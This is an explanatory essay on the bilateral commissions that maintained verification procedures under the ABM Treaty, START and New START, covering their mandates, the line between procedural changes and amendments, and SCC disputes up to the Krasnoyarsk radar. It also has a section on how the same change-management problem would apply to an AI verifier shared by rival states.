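# Bilateral Consultative Commissions and Changes to Verification Procedures: From the ABM Treaty to an AI Verifier

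## What are consultative commissions, and why do verification procedures need changing?

A consultative commission is a standing body in which delegations from the parties to an arms control treaty discuss compliance and agree on how to carry out the treaty. The United States and the Soviet Union, and later Russia, created one under each of their nuclear arms control treaties, beginning in 1972. Much of the commissions' work was small and technical. On 11 April 2017, for instance, the American and Russian commissioners signed an agreement in Geneva that revised the list of American radiation detectors for use in inspections, and the change took effect the same day without a new treaty. The Pentagon has posted the text online in a collection that begins with the Bilateral Consultative Commission's *Agreement Number 1* (2012), the first of eight numbered agreements the commission signed between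 2012 and 2017.

New START, the treaty behind those inspections, took far longer to put in place. The US and Russian presidents signed it on 8 April 2010, and it entered into force ten months later, after more than twenty Senate hearings, a Senate vote of 71 to 26 and approval by both houses of the Russian parliament, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2022). If every new detector had to go through the same process, inspectors would mostly work with old ones.

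### How rivals check on each other

Verification means finding out whether the other side is keeping a treaty. Under New START, it began with declarations, in which each country gave the other a database of its missiles, launchers and bombers, with their types and locations. The two sides exchanged updated versions every March and September. To keep the data current between exchanges, each side had to notify the other when it moved a missile from one declared base to another or when a new missile left the factory.

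Each side then compared these declarations with what it could see for itself. *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*, another Congressional Research Service report, explains that most of the information comes from national technical means, a treaty term for a state's own satellites and other sensors. The parties promised not to interfere with each other's sensors or hide weapons from them. They also exchanged telemetry, the data that a missile broadcasts about its performance during a test flight. New START allowed this for up to five launches a year, but in practice the two sides agreed on one.

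Satellites can count silos but cannot see how many warheads each missile carries, so the parties needed inspectors on the ground. According to the Congressional Research Service, a team arrived at a base at short notice, and its hosts told it how many warheads were on each missile there. The team then picked one missile. The hosts opened its front end, usually with covers over the reentry vehicles (the parts that carry warheads back through the atmosphere), and the inspectors counted the vehicles and compared the count with the briefing. Each side could make ten visits a year to bases with deployed weapons, and eight more to places such as storage depots, repair plants and test ranges. The hosts could not know in advance which missile the team would choose, so hiding extra warheads on any of them was risky even though the team checked only one.

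None of this proves compliance. Paul Nitze, who had advised President Reagan on arms control, told the Senate in 1988 that a related treaty on medium-range missiles offered "high confidence, not perfect confidence". The working standard was that each side should detect a militarily significant violation early enough to respond. In *Monitoring, Verification, & Compliance Resolution in US-Russian Arms Control*, a paper for the United Nations' disarmament research institute, Podvig and Woolf (2019) stress that the two governments shared data, but each analysed the evidence at home and decided for itself whether the other was complying. Such assessments are "almost always a matter of judgment".

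The methods also differ in how much consent they need. A country can launch a better satellite or train better analysts without asking anyone. An inspection takes place on the other side's territory, a few metres from its most closely guarded weapons, so the negotiators settled in advance what inspectors could bring, where they could stand and what they could measure. New START had a short main text, a longer protocol and three technical annexes, all legally binding. One annex listed the detection equipment, down to the number of neutron detectors and the cables and electronic counters that went with them. This detail protects the host from espionage and the inspector from obstruction, but it also goes out of date.

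### Three treaties and their commissions

The table summarizes three treaties, and later sections examine the record of their commissions. Its dates and limits come mainly from *ABM Treaty* and *New START Treaty*, two reference pages by the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a Washington non-profit, and from the treaty text in the *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), a collection of documents for diplomats. ABM stands for anti-ballistic missile, and START for Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty.

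| Treaty | What it limited | How the parties verified it | Commission | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABM Treaty (signed 26 May 1972) | Defences against long-range missiles: two sites per side, cut to one by a 1974 protocol, with up to 100 interceptors at a site | National technical means only | Standing Consultative Commission (SCC) | 3 October 1972 to 13 June 2002 |
| START (signed 31 July 1991) | Long-range missiles and bombers, and the warheads counted for them | National technical means, data exchanges, notifications, many kinds of inspection, permanent monitoring at missile assembly plants, open telemetry | Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission (JCIC) | 1994 to 5 December 2009 |
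| New START (signed 8 April 2010) | 1,550 deployed warheads; 700 deployed missiles and bombers; 800 launchers and bombers, deployed or not | National technical means, data exchanges, notifications, up to 18 inspections a year, some telemetry | Bilateral Consultative Commission (BCC) | 5 February 2011 to 5 February 2026 |

Each treaty's verification rules shaped what its commission had to do. The ABM Treaty gave neither side a right to visit the other's sites, so the SCC had no inspection procedures to maintain and dealt instead with matters such as how to dismantle surplus equipment. START introduced on-site inspections with lengthy rules, which the JCIC had to maintain. The BCC took over a reduced version of the same system.

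All three treaties have now ended. New START allowed only one extension, which the parties used in 2021. At the end of September 2026, DeCamp (2026) reported in *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’* that the United States and Russia had no nuclear arms control treaty in effect and had not begun negotiating a replacement.

### How a commission works

Each party sends a delegation led by a commissioner, who signs on the party's behalf. A State Department photograph, *Fifth Session of the Bilateral Consultative Commission Under the New START Treaty* (2013), shows Ambassador John Ordway and Vladimir Leontyev in Geneva, signing a routine decision on how many missile launches the exchange of telemetry would cover that year. The START commission was designed for two members but grew to five after the Soviet Union broke up, when Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine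 became parties to START alongside Russia and the United States.

The US government's article-by-article analysis of the treaty, *New START ABA*, sets out the BCC's rules of procedure, which closely followed those of the JCIC. The commission met at least twice a year unless the parties agreed otherwise. Either side could demand a session and put any question within the commission's remit on the agenda. Between sessions, the two governments wrote to each other through diplomatic channels or their Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which handle treaty messages. Each government paid its own costs.

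Sessions usually took place in Geneva and often lasted about two weeks, and the proceedings were confidential. The thirteenth session of the BCC ran from 29 March to 11 April 2017. The commissioners signed the detector agreement on the last day, but the Congressional Research Service noted that the State Department had given no public details of the session's substance. Outsiders can read many of the texts that the commissions produced, but they rarely learn who wanted a change, who resisted it or what the two sides traded to get it.

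A commission decides only by agreement. In the BCC, a decision required both commissioners to sign each document in English and Russian, and the two versions had equal authority. Podvig and Woolf contrast this with many multilateral conventions, which set up an independent organisation to collect data, rule on disputes and enforce compliance. Washington and Moscow gave their commissions none of these powers, and no provision punished a violator. When talks in a commission failed, ambassadors or presidents could take up the matter, and the last resort was to leave the treaty.

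A body this weak has considerable advantages. Two rivals that would never submit their nuclear forces to a court could still meet, exchange technical data and look for a compromise, and an explanation or a small change in procedure could settle most of the questions that came up. The number of agreements reached under START suggests that this worked. A US diplomatic cable, republished by the New Zealand news site Scoop as *Start Follow-On Negotiations, Geneva* (2009), contains the text of JCIC Agreement 56, dated October 2009.

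The drawback is that either side can halt the work. A commission is deadlocked when it cannot decide because one party refuses to agree or even to meet, as Russia refused to meet in the BCC in the years before New START expired. Podvig and Woolf conclude from three disputes that success often depends more on political will than on technical merit. The cases support this conclusion, but three is a small number. The United States was the accuser in two of them, and in the third, over a new Russian missile, it apparently chose not to make an accusation. Podvig and Woolf acknowledge that they leave out complaints from Moscow, but they expect the same conclusions to hold for those.

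### Why procedures go out of date

Some revisions start with unclear wording in the treaty. New START defined a mobile launcher as a launching mechanism together with the "self-propelled device" that carries it. A locomotive pulls a railway car, so the car is not self-propelled, and critics asked whether Russia could put missiles on trains outside the treaty's limits. The Congressional Research Service thought that other definitions in the treaty closed the gap, and that the parties could use the Bilateral Consultative Commission (BCC) to adjust the wording if the case arose. The BCC did discuss smaller questions of this kind. In November 2013 the two delegations considered what it meant in practice to reproduce a missile's identification number "directly on" its launcher in a submarine, and they recorded their understanding in the BCC's *New START BCC Plenary Statements (from BCC VI)* (2013).

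Verification procedures also need changing when weapons change. In 2007 Russia tested the RS-24, a missile that looked essentially identical to an older type, and the JCIC agreed that Russia would attach a red-painted box to the RS-24's container so that inspectors could tell the two apart.

Procedures also need changing because equipment wears out or goes out of production. Before their 2017 detector agreement, the same two governments had made one in June 2005 under an earlier treaty, START, entitled "Replacement of Radiation Detection Equipment". Its text is in another American cable, Scoop's *JCIC-XXVII* (2005).

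Some situations also arose that nobody had provided for. Both sides had to be within New START's limits by 5 February 2018, about three weeks before the end of a six-month reporting period. In October 2017 the commissioners agreed to end the period on 5 February instead, so that the exchanged data could show each side's forces on the date of the deadline.

In all these cases, the parties still wanted the same limits but needed a way to keep checking them when some detail of the procedure no longer fit the facts. How far a commission may change such details before it is rewriting the treaty is a legal question, and the parties drew that line with some care in all three treaties.

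### Why an AI verifier raises the problem more often

An AI verifier is an AI system that two rival states have accepted to help judge whether they are keeping an agreement. It might, for example, search satellite images for undeclared launchers or compare inspection reports with declared data. None of the three treaties provided for such a system, so the history of the commissions applies to it only by analogy. The analogy is fairly close in one respect. Once both sides have accepted the system, both are subject to any later change to its weights (the numbers a model acquires in training), its software, its instructions or the threshold at which it raises an alarm.

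Every cause of revision described above would apply to an AI verifier, and probably at shorter intervals. A new missile may look unlike anything in the system's training images. Engineers also have to fix security flaws in software, sometimes within days. A commission that meets twice a year can manage a detector list that changes once in a decade, but it is much less clear that it could keep up with revisions to an AI verifier.

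An AI verifier would also take over part of the analysis that Washington and Moscow always did separately. Under the old treaties, each government could improve its own analysis whenever it liked. If the two sides rely on one system, neither can improve it without the other's consent, and each has reason to distrust the other's position on an update. The state that proposes an update may be fixing a genuine fault or teaching the system to overlook something at its own bases. The state that objects may fear that kind of tampering, or may want to keep a blind spot it has found in the current version.

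## What can a commission change without a new ratification?

Under the nuclear treaties, who could approve a change to a shared verification system depended on what the change did. The commissioners could settle technical changes themselves, but an amendment, which alters the rights or obligations in a treaty, needed a new ratification. In the United States, ratification requires the consent of two-thirds of the senators present.

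### Three mandates compared

The table compares the powers each treaty gave its commission. The wording for the SCC is from the ABM Treaty (1972). The wording for the JCIC is from the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *START I Treaty* and the U.S. State Department's *Protocol on the Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission*. The wording for the BCC is from the main text of New START, the *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Russian Federation*, and from the US government's *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents*, which summarizes the part of the protocol on the commission.

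| Subject | SCC (ABM Treaty, Article XIII) | JCIC (START, Article XV and JCIC Protocol) | BCC (New START, Articles XII and XV, and Part Six of the Protocol) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance questions | Consider them | Resolve them | Resolve them |
| Making the treaty work better | Consider proposals to increase its viability, including amendments | Agree on additional measures to improve its viability and effectiveness | Same as JCIC |
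| New weapons | Consider changes in the strategic situation | Resolve how the treaty applies to a new kind of strategic weapon, after a formal notification | Resolve the same question; either party may raise it |
| Other subjects | Unintended interference with satellites, voluntary information, further arms limits | None listed | Discuss how missile defence interceptors differ from long-range missiles; discuss any other issue a party raises |
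| Changing agreed text without an amendment | No provision | Protocols, if substantive rights and obligations stay the same | Protocol and its annexes, on the same condition |
| The commission's own procedures | The parties may amend its regulations | The parties may agree on additional ones | Same as JCIC |

The SCC could discuss a wide range of subjects, but the ABM Treaty gave it the power to agree only on procedures and dates for destroying or dismantling surplus missile defences. Any amendment the delegations worked out in the SCC still had to be ratified under Article XIV.

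A protocol that Nixon and Brezhnev signed in July 1974 followed this division. It cut the number of permitted missile defence sites from two per side to one. Because that changed a limit in the treaty, the protocol required ratification. It also let each side switch once from its chosen site to the other permitted location, and left the procedures for announcing a switch and dismantling the old site to the SCC.

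START's negotiators gave the JCIC much stronger verbs, "resolve" and "agree", for a practical reason. Article XVII made every annex and protocol an integral part of the treaty and required ratification of the whole package, so the rules on inspections had the same legal rank as the limits on missiles. Without an exception, even a small correction to those rules would have needed a Senate vote. Under the exception at the end of the JCIC's own protocol, the parties would agree in the commission on any necessary changes to that protocol that did not affect "substantive rights or obligations", without using the amendment procedure. An American legal analysis of the treaty, *START I*, describes the same arrangement for the protocol on converting and eliminating weapons.

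New START has a single clause governing changes to the whole protocol. Under Article XV(1), amendments go through the same procedure as the original treaty. Under Article XV(2), the parties "shall use" the BCC for changes to the protocol that do not affect substantive rights and obligations. The *Article-by-Article Analysis* says this covers the three technical annexes, and calls the power to improve viability and effectiveness "an important tool" in carrying out START.

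The BCC had five areas of authority. Like the JCIC, it could resolve compliance questions, agree on measures to improve the treaty's viability and effectiveness, and resolve whether the treaty applied to a new kind of weapon. The other two areas were new, but they only allowed discussion. The commission could discuss the features that distinguish missile defence interceptors and their launchers from long-range missiles, and any other issue that either side wanted to raise.

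The Bilateral Consultative Commission (BCC) used both of its decision-making powers. Its third, fourth and fifth agreements cite the viability and effectiveness power and add something to the existing rules, such as a right to use equipment that detects tampering. The last three agreements cite Article XV(2) and change a date or a passage in the protocol. A few other questions needed neither power, because the treaty had left them for the commission to decide. For example, the parties could publish most of the data they received from each other only if they agreed to in the BCC.

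The Moscow Treaty of 2002, a short agreement on warhead numbers that came between START and New START, also created a commission. But that commission could not decide on any verification measures, according to the Senate Committee on Foreign Relations' *Treaty with Russia on Measures for Further Reduction and Limitation* (2010). The Moscow Treaty relied on START for verification, and START was due to expire three years before the Moscow Treaty's own limits took effect.

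### Which changes are substantive?

Article XV(2) sets two tests, the first of which is that the commission can change only the protocol. It therefore cannot change anything in the main treaty, including the limit of 1,550 warheads, the rules for counting them and the ban on putting missile defence interceptors in silos built for long-range missiles.

The second test, whether a change affects substantive rights or obligations, matters more because the protocol contains much more than procedure. Its first part defines 90 terms, including "warhead", which the treaty uses as a unit of account. A new definition could change how many weapons each side may keep even if the limit stayed at 1,550. The protocol also sets inspection quotas. Cutting the yearly visits to storage depots and similar sites from eight to two would surely affect a substantive right, though it would change only one figure.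 The clause does not define "substantive", and the two governments had no court that could rule on its meaning.

**A reporting date** is the easiest case of a change that needs no new ratification. When the commissioners moved the end of a reporting period to 5 February 2018, each side still had to report the same categories of data within 30 days of that date. The next period began on 6 February, so there was no gap between the two. The commissioners' agreement expired once both sides had sent the last reports it covered.

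**A detector list** is a slightly harder case. The April 2017 agreement replaced two lines in an annex. It also allowed each side to put its own seals on the detector cases, and it required any inspector's detector found to measure radiation other than neutrons to leave the country. In ordinary language, those are new rights and obligations. The commissioners nevertheless relied on Article XV(2), so they apparently took "substantive" to mean something like the basic bargain. Under that bargain, inspectors could still check that an object was not nuclear, and hosts could still keep them from learning anything more.

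**A new class of weapon** may require an amendment, depending on whether the treaty already covers it. New START distinguished between new types and new kinds. A new type, such as the next model of long-range missile, met the treaty's definitions, so the limits applied to it and its owner had to exhibit it to the other side. A new kind was an offensive weapon of strategic range that did not fit the definitions of existing weapons. The BCC could resolve whether the treaty applied to it, because that is a matter of interpretation. If the two sides concluded that it did not apply but wanted to limit the weapon anyway, they would need an amendment, because they would be adding an obligation.

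The commission also had little power over new weapons. American negotiators told the Russians that they would not regard future non-nuclear systems as new kinds of strategic weapon, even if they had strategic range, unless they otherwise met the treaty's definitions. If one side deployed such a system and the other objected, the *Article-by-Article Analysis* says, the deploying side had to try to resolve the dispute in the BCC. It did not have to delay the deployment in the meantime.

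### How the Senate policed the line

The boundary matters to American senators because a President who can change a treaty through a commission does not need their votes. In the 1990s the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, made this complaint about planned changes to the ABM Treaty in *Clinton is Bypassing the Senate on the ABM Treaty*. When New START came up for approval, the U.S. Senate (2010) wrote safeguards into its resolution of 22 December.

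Condition 8 required the President to consult the chairman and the senior minority member of the Foreign Relations Committee at least 15 days before a BCC meeting on certain proposals. The consultation was about whether the proposal would amount to an amendment. Only these two senators had to be consulted, and they could object and perhaps oppose the proposal in other ways, but condition 8 gave them no veto.

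Condition 8 also had a possible gap. It covered proposals for "additional measures" to improve the treaty's viability or effectiveness, and questions about new kinds of weapon, but it did not mention changes to the protocol under Article XV(2). The executive branch had presented that article as an extension of the viability and effectiveness power, so the natural reading is that condition 8 covered those changes too. Still, a President who wanted to avoid the consultation could have argued that it did not.

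The Senate went further on three subjects and stated in advance what would count as an amendment. The United States included these "understandings" in its instrument of ratification, the document it exchanged with Russia to bring the treaty into force, so Russia knew about them from the start.

Any limit on missile defence deployment beyond the ban on sharing silos would need the Senate's consent, even if the two sides agreed on it in the BCC. The same applied to any ban on deploying non-nuclear weapons of strategic range and any restriction on researching, developing or testing them.

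The understanding on rail-mobile missiles divides one problem between the commission and the Senate. Critics had found a gap in the definition of a mobile launcher. To close it, the Senate declared that a long-range missile on a train would count as an intercontinental missile, and that the launching mechanism together with its railcar would count as a launcher, both within the treaty's limits. The BCC would then work out how the rules on basing, notification and inspection applied to trains. If the resulting rights or obligations would "differ significantly" from those for other mobile launchers, the agreement would be an amendment and go to the Senate.

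That is probably the most useful explanation of "substantive" in the American documents. It compares the new rules with the existing rules for the most similar weapon to see how far they depart from them. The commission can adapt what the parties agreed to new equipment, but it cannot use the new equipment as a reason to change the agreement itself. What counts as "significantly" is still a matter of judgment.

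The Senate also put a condition on the yearly telemetry decision, which clearly belonged to the commission. Before agreeing to share data from a test of a conventionally armed long-range strike system, the President had to certify to two Senate committees that sharing it served national security and would not make the system less effective. The President also had to certify either that the data showed the system to be outside the treaty's limits or that Russia was offering significant telemetry on a newer weapon in return.

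### Could the commission enlarge its own powers?

Some critics thought the treaty gave the commission too much power. Christopher Ford, a former American nonproliferation official, made this argument in *"New START" and Missile Defense* (2010), while the Senate was still considering the treaty. He pointed out that Article XV(2) covers the entire protocol, including Part Six, which defines what the BCC may do. The commission could therefore change the text that defines its own authority, and any such change would bind the United States as firmly as an amendment, without a Senate vote.

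Ford also quoted Stephen Hadley, George W. Bush's national security adviser, who called the power "troubling" and urged the Senate to prohibit the commission from using it. But in testimony to the Senate Committee on Foreign Relations, Hadley described the treaty itself as "an important contribution" to relations with Russia.

The practical worry was missile defence. The treaty's preamble refers to a relationship between offensive and defensive weapons, and Russia had said that it might withdraw if American defences grew. Ford reported that some conservatives feared what might happen when Russian diplomats raised the issue in the BCC with Obama administration officials who were themselves unenthusiastic about missile defence. Ford added that under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, later agreements between the parties help determine what a treaty means, and that BCC decisions would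 presumably qualify. The United States has not ratified that convention, but many lawyers regard its rules as customary law.

Ford reads Part Six correctly, since the main treaty does not define the commission's authority and only refers to the protocol. But Article XV of the main treaty limits that authority, so the BCC could not have altered substantive rights or obligations even by rewriting all of Part Six. The objection applies more strongly to START, where the clause restricting changes to the JCIC's protocol was in that protocol itself.

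The JCIC changed its own rules in October 1992, when it adopted its first agreement, *Additional Procedures Governing the Operation of the Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission*. The agreement cites both the parties' right to agree on additional procedures and the protocol that had brought Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine into START. The U.S. State Department's *Annex 1 to the JCIC Protocol* shows new provisions replacing old ones. Some of the changes were clerical, such as making five copies of each document, but others were more significant. A state that had not signed an agreement could now become bound by it if it failed to respond within 30 days. Parties could also agree to observe a new agreement temporarily before it entered into force, provided that it did not alter "the rights and obligations under the Treaty".

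This precedent supports both sides of the argument. A commission can change how states come to be bound, which is more than an administrative detail. But the JCIC was adapting to three new members, and it allowed temporary observance only for agreements that didn't alter the basic terms of the treaty. The wording of that limit omits "substantive", so on its face it is stricter than the rule for changing the protocol.

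Hadley and Ford's objection was more about the President than about Russia. Russia could never impose a new limit on the United States, since the BCC decided only by agreement, but they worried that a President might accept one that the Senate would have refused. Hadley advised the Senate to prohibit changes to the protocol. The Senate instead chose consultation and reserved for itself the subjects it cared about most. This seems adequate for those subjects. For other subjects, the "substantive" test depended on the executive's good faith and on two well-informed senators.

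Ford did not think collusion very likely, and wrote that the history of such bodies pointed to a greater danger of "paralyzing disagreement and ineffectiveness". The main example was the SCC's long failure to resolve a dispute over a Soviet radar. The BCC's record has supported this view. None of its eight numbered agreements limits missile defence or widens the commission's powers, and it eventually stopped meeting.

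A commission can still change what a treaty prohibits, without changing its text, by agreeing on what the words mean, a risk that Ford's essay touches on. In 1978, for example, the SCC agreed on what it meant to test a missile "in an ABM mode", a phrase on which several of the ABM Treaty's prohibitions depended. A rule about changes to the text does not cover such agreements. The Senate's 2010 understandings cover them on their three subjects, because they apply to any new limits agreed in the BCC, whatever form the agreement takes.

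### Russia's side of the line

The treaties left ratification to "the constitutional procedures of each Party", so Moscow was free to differ from Washington on which changes needed it. Its practice is harder to trace, but in at least one case the Duma, the lower house of parliament, wanted the US Senate to vote on a commission's work, as Clinton's critics in Washington did. In 2000 the Duma made the entry into force of START II, a follow-on to START, depend on American ratification of the missile defence agreements that the SCC had reached in 1997.

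All eight BCC agreements, including the three that changed the protocol, entered into force on signature. This is indirect evidence that, for routine changes, the Russian government did not have to wait for a parliamentary vote after its commissioner had signed. The 2021 extension of New START was handled differently. The US executive branch extended the treaty on its own authority, on the view that Senate consent was not needed, but in Russia both houses of parliament voted to ratify the extension first. Russia seems to have left detector lists and reporting dates to its executive, but treated another five years of the same limits as a matter for parliament.

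## What did the ABM Treaty commission agree, and where did it fail?

The SCC had the narrowest powers of the three commissions and lasted the longest, from December 1972 until the ABM Treaty ended in June 2002. In its first six years, the delegations wrote detailed rules for dismantling missile defences, agreed on the meaning of a key phrase in the treaty, and settled most of the complaints that either government raised. In the 1980s, they made no progress in a dispute over one Soviet radar. In the 1990s, they spent nearly four years negotiating agreements that never took effect.

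### How the commission started

American and Soviet negotiators agreed in 1969, at the first session of the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), that they would need a permanent joint body, according to the CIA's *Standing Consultative Commission (SCC)* (1976). A working group from the two SALT delegations drafted the memorandum that created this body, the SCC, and the governments signed it on 21 December 1972. The same group wrote the SCC's regulations, nine short paragraphs that the commissioners signed at their first official meeting on 30 May 1973. The SCC was also responsible for a 1971 agreement on reducing the risk of nuclear war and for the Interim Agreement of 1972, which froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles.

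Much of what outsiders know about the early years comes from one closed hearing in September 1979, when senators questioned Sidney Graybeal, the first American commissioner, and Robert Buchheim, who then held the post. The declassified transcript is in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Briefing on SALT I Compliance* (1979), along with a State Department report on each complaint. Both witnesses knew the record intimately but were hardly neutral. The committee was considering SALT II, a new treaty on offensive weapons, and the Carter administration wanted to show that the Soviet Union had kept the old agreements. The censors also removed several answers on the points the senators were pressing.

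Buchheim told the committee that the SCC delegations spent most of their time on procedures for carrying out the agreements and only a small fraction on compliance disputes. That fraction was divided about equally between American and Soviet complaints, because the Soviet side insisted on rough balance and would find something to complain about if it was falling behind.

The President, not the commissioners, decided which complaints the American side would make, after an interagency group had assembled the intelligence and set out options. Graybeal believed that the Soviet replies also came from the country's top leaders.

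### Dismantling that satellites could see

Because there were no inspections, the delegations had to agree on how to destroy surplus launchers so that the destruction would be clearly visible to satellites for some time afterward.

The foreign ministers, Kissinger and Gromyko, signed the results in Moscow on 3 July 1974. The *Protocol on Procedures Governing Replacement, Dismantling or Destruction* set the general standards for missile defences. Each side had to leave dismantled components unusable for missile defence and ensure that satellites could detect any attempt to restore them. Restoring a component could not take substantially less time than building a new one, and neither side could prolong the dismantling work unreasonably.

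The restoration-time standard is a sensible way to define destruction. If repairing a wrecked launcher takes as long as building another, the owner saves no time by repairing it. The other side also has as much time to notice the repair as it would have to notice new construction.

An attachment, *Procedures Governing Dismantling or Destruction, and Notification Thereof, for ABM Systems*, set out specific steps for meeting these standards. For a surplus silo launcher at a test range, the owner had to demolish or dismantle the structures above ground and the headworks at the top of the silo, and remove the launch rails. It had three months to finish once the work began. It could remove the debris, but it had to wait six months before filling the silo with earth, presumably to give satellites enough clear days to photograph it. The owner then reported the work in the SCC, where such notifications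 were due twice a year.

The attachment had separate instructions for Malmstrom, an air force base in Montana where the United States had started building a missile defence site and then abandoned it. Workers had to cut the metal reinforcing rods off the radar buildings, and any building whose walls had been started had to stand uncovered for six months. When the Americans reported in late 1974 that they had finished, the Soviet side questioned one detail. The Americans showed photographs of the site before and after the work, which seems to have settled the question.

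Replacement was a harder problem than destruction. If one side starts building new launchers while it is still demolishing old ones, the two sides may disagree about how many it has on a given day. The commissioners dealt with this in a supplement they signed in October 1976, with a second attachment called *Procedures Governing Replacement, Dismantling or Destruction*. For each type of component, they chose an event visible to satellites at which a new one began to count and an old one stopped.

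A new launcher counted as soon as construction went beyond digging the hole. An old silo launcher stopped counting once its owner had taken away the interceptors and their warheads, then removed the door and everything above ground and dismantled the headworks. Work on the new launcher could not start until this was done. The owner then had three months to destroy the silo's concrete to a depth of at least five metres, and had to leave the shaft open for at least six months. Radars are much larger, so the limit for dismantling them was a year.

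The supplement also covered the one permitted move to the other defence site, though neither side ever moved. A side that moved had to announce the location before starting construction, and could start on no more than half of the new components until it had dismantled half of the old ones.

The State Department sent the 1974 procedures to the relevant committees of Congress for information but did not ask for the Senate's consent. Graybeal explained that, although the procedures were legally binding, they imposed no new obligation "in terms of limits". His reasoning is close to the distinction between procedure and substance that later treaties spelled out.

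### What counted as a test

The SCC's other main product was a definition of testing "in an ABM mode", a term the ABM Treaty had left undefined. Article VI prohibited each side from giving its non-ABM missiles, launchers and radars the ability to counter long-range missiles, and from testing them in an ABM mode. This was meant to stop either country from turning its many air defences, which were legal, into a nationwide missile defence.

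The gap soon caused trouble. In 1973 and 1974, American intelligence saw signs that the radar of the SA-5, a Soviet anti-aircraft system, was tracking long-range missiles during test flights. The State Department considered this ambiguous. The Soviets might have been using the radar to measure the performance of their own missiles, which would have been harmless, or they might have been taking the first step towards giving the SA-5 a role in missile defence. Such a role would have required much more testing, as well as visible changes to the rest of the system, which never appeared.

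The United States raised the matter in early 1975. The Soviet delegation denied that any air defence radar had been tested in an ABM mode, and added that the treaty did not restrict the use of such radars for safety or measurement at test ranges. This was awkward for the Americans, who had made the same exception in a unilateral statement in April 1972. Graybeal admitted that the statement "may have hurt us". The Soviets never conceded the point, but the radar activity stopped soon afterwards.

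The commissioners did not initial an agreed statement on the phrase until 1 November 1978. *Statement by Commissioner Buchheim* (Buchheim, 1978) set out how the two sides understood the exception for radars built and used only as measuring instruments. The main restriction concerned phased-array radars, which steer their beams electronically and can follow many objects at once. The delegations defined a radar's "potential" as its average power in watts multiplied by its antenna area in square metres. A phased-array instrument with a potential above three million could stand only at an agreed ABM test range. One with a lower potential could also stand where test missiles came down if it measured long-range missiles in flight, or anywhere if it did not. Instruments of other designs could stand anywhere.

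The commissioners also agreed that a missile passing through a radar's field of view did not by itself amount to tracking, and that they would discuss any remaining doubts in the SCC. *Statement by Commissioner Ustinov* records the same understandings for the Soviet side. The agreement applied from the day the two commissioners initialled it.

Satellites could check some parts of this definition better than others. Photographs show a radar's location, and analysts can estimate its size and power. But whether its owner built it "only" as an instrument is a question of purpose, and two governments looking at the same building can disagree about its purpose indefinitely.

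Graybeal, who had left the SCC two years before the statement, saw some value in vagueness. He told the senators that precise numerical limits on ABM testing might have led the other side to design around them, while general language made it easier to challenge suspicious activity. His argument has considerable merit, but general language also makes it easier for the accused side to deny a violation.

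### Complaints the commission settled quietly

The State Department's 1979 report lists eight complaints by the United States and six by the Soviet Union. Several were misunderstandings. In 1973, for instance, the United States found new silos under construction at Soviet missile bases. New missile silos would have violated the Interim Agreement, but the Soviet Union said these were protected launch-control posts. American intelligence gradually came to agree, and the United States closed the matter in early 1977.

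Another dispute led to a clearer rule. The treaty allowed ABM radars at test ranges, and in October 1975 a new radar appeared on the Kamchatka Peninsula, where Soviet test missiles landed. Kamchatka was not on a list of test ranges that the United States had given the Soviet delegation in 1972, and the Soviets had neither confirmed nor corrected the list. After discussion in the SCC, they acknowledged Kamchatka and Sary Shagan in Kazakhstan as their only ABM test ranges, and the two sides clarified how either could establish another.

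The most serious breach was a missed deadline. Under the procedures for offensive missiles, the Soviet Union had to dismantle an old launcher within four months after the submarine carrying its replacement began sea trials. By early 1976 it was late with 41 launchers. The Americans had decided to complain, but the Soviets admitted the delay first. They promised to finish by 1 June and accepted an American demand to start no more sea trials until they had.

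According to the State Department, the Soviets met both conditions, apart from later "minor procedural discrepancies". The newspaper columnist Jack Anderson, citing CIA documents, wrote that the launchers had survived until October and that the Soviet assurances were a lie. Graybeal and a CIA official, Raymond McCrory, rejected Anderson's further claim that the Soviet Union had exceeded its limit on launchers, but neither addressed the October date in the published transcript.

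Senator Edmund Muskie asked whether breaking the procedures also meant breaking the agreement behind them. McCrory left the question to the lawyers, but he saw no evidence that the Soviets had ever had more working launchers than the Interim Agreement allowed. Graybeal said the Soviets had clearly violated binding procedures, and that this was the only violation he knew of. So a party can break a commission's rules in ways that have no military importance, and the parties have to decide how much such breaches matter to them.

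The Soviet complaint that Graybeal took most seriously was about shelters over missile silos. In 1973 the United States began to place prefabricated shelters of about 2,700 square feet over silos while crews worked on them. Between four and twelve were in use at any time, each for up to four weeks. The Americans said the shelters kept the weather out, but the Soviets said they also kept satellites from seeing into the silos, which the Interim Agreement prohibited if it was deliberate. In 1977 the United States reduced the shelters by almost half. The Soviets were still not satisfied, and in May 1979, as the two governments were finishing SALT II, the United States stopped using them.

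In most of these cases the accused side could explain itself or change its practice without giving up much, and the other side could confirm the result with its own satellites. Privacy probably helped too. Buchheim said the Soviets would tolerate blunt language, including the word "cheating", in a closed meeting but reacted badly to the same charge in public. Muskie pointed out that secrecy did harm at home, because voters read specific accusations in the press, got only general assurances from the President in reply, and tended to believe the accusations.

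The commission could not settle a dispute over a limit that the parties had never agreed on. During SALT I, the United States wanted to define a "heavy" missile by its volume. The Soviets refused, and the Americans issued their own definition as a unilateral statement. The large SS-19 missile that later appeared was inconsistent with the American statement but not with the Interim Agreement. The SCC discussed the issue briefly in 1975 and then left it to the SALT II negotiators, who agreed on a dividing line. Graybeal thought the issue belonged there, because the United States was "likely to buy the same horse twice" if it negotiated the same point in two forums.

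### The radar near Krasnoyarsk

The treaty's rules on early-warning radars were fairly clear. The Arms Control Association's *The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty at a Glance* explains that each side could deploy them only on the edge of its territory and facing outward. Such radars can warn of an attack but are badly placed to guide interceptors over the interior. Because large radars take longer to build than any other part of a nationwide missile defence, the rule would make preparations for one visible years in advance.

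In 1983 American satellites found a large phased-array radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, in central Siberia. It was more than 700 kilometres from the nearest border and faced northeast across some 4,600 kilometres of Soviet territory. The United States began to press Moscow about it that July.

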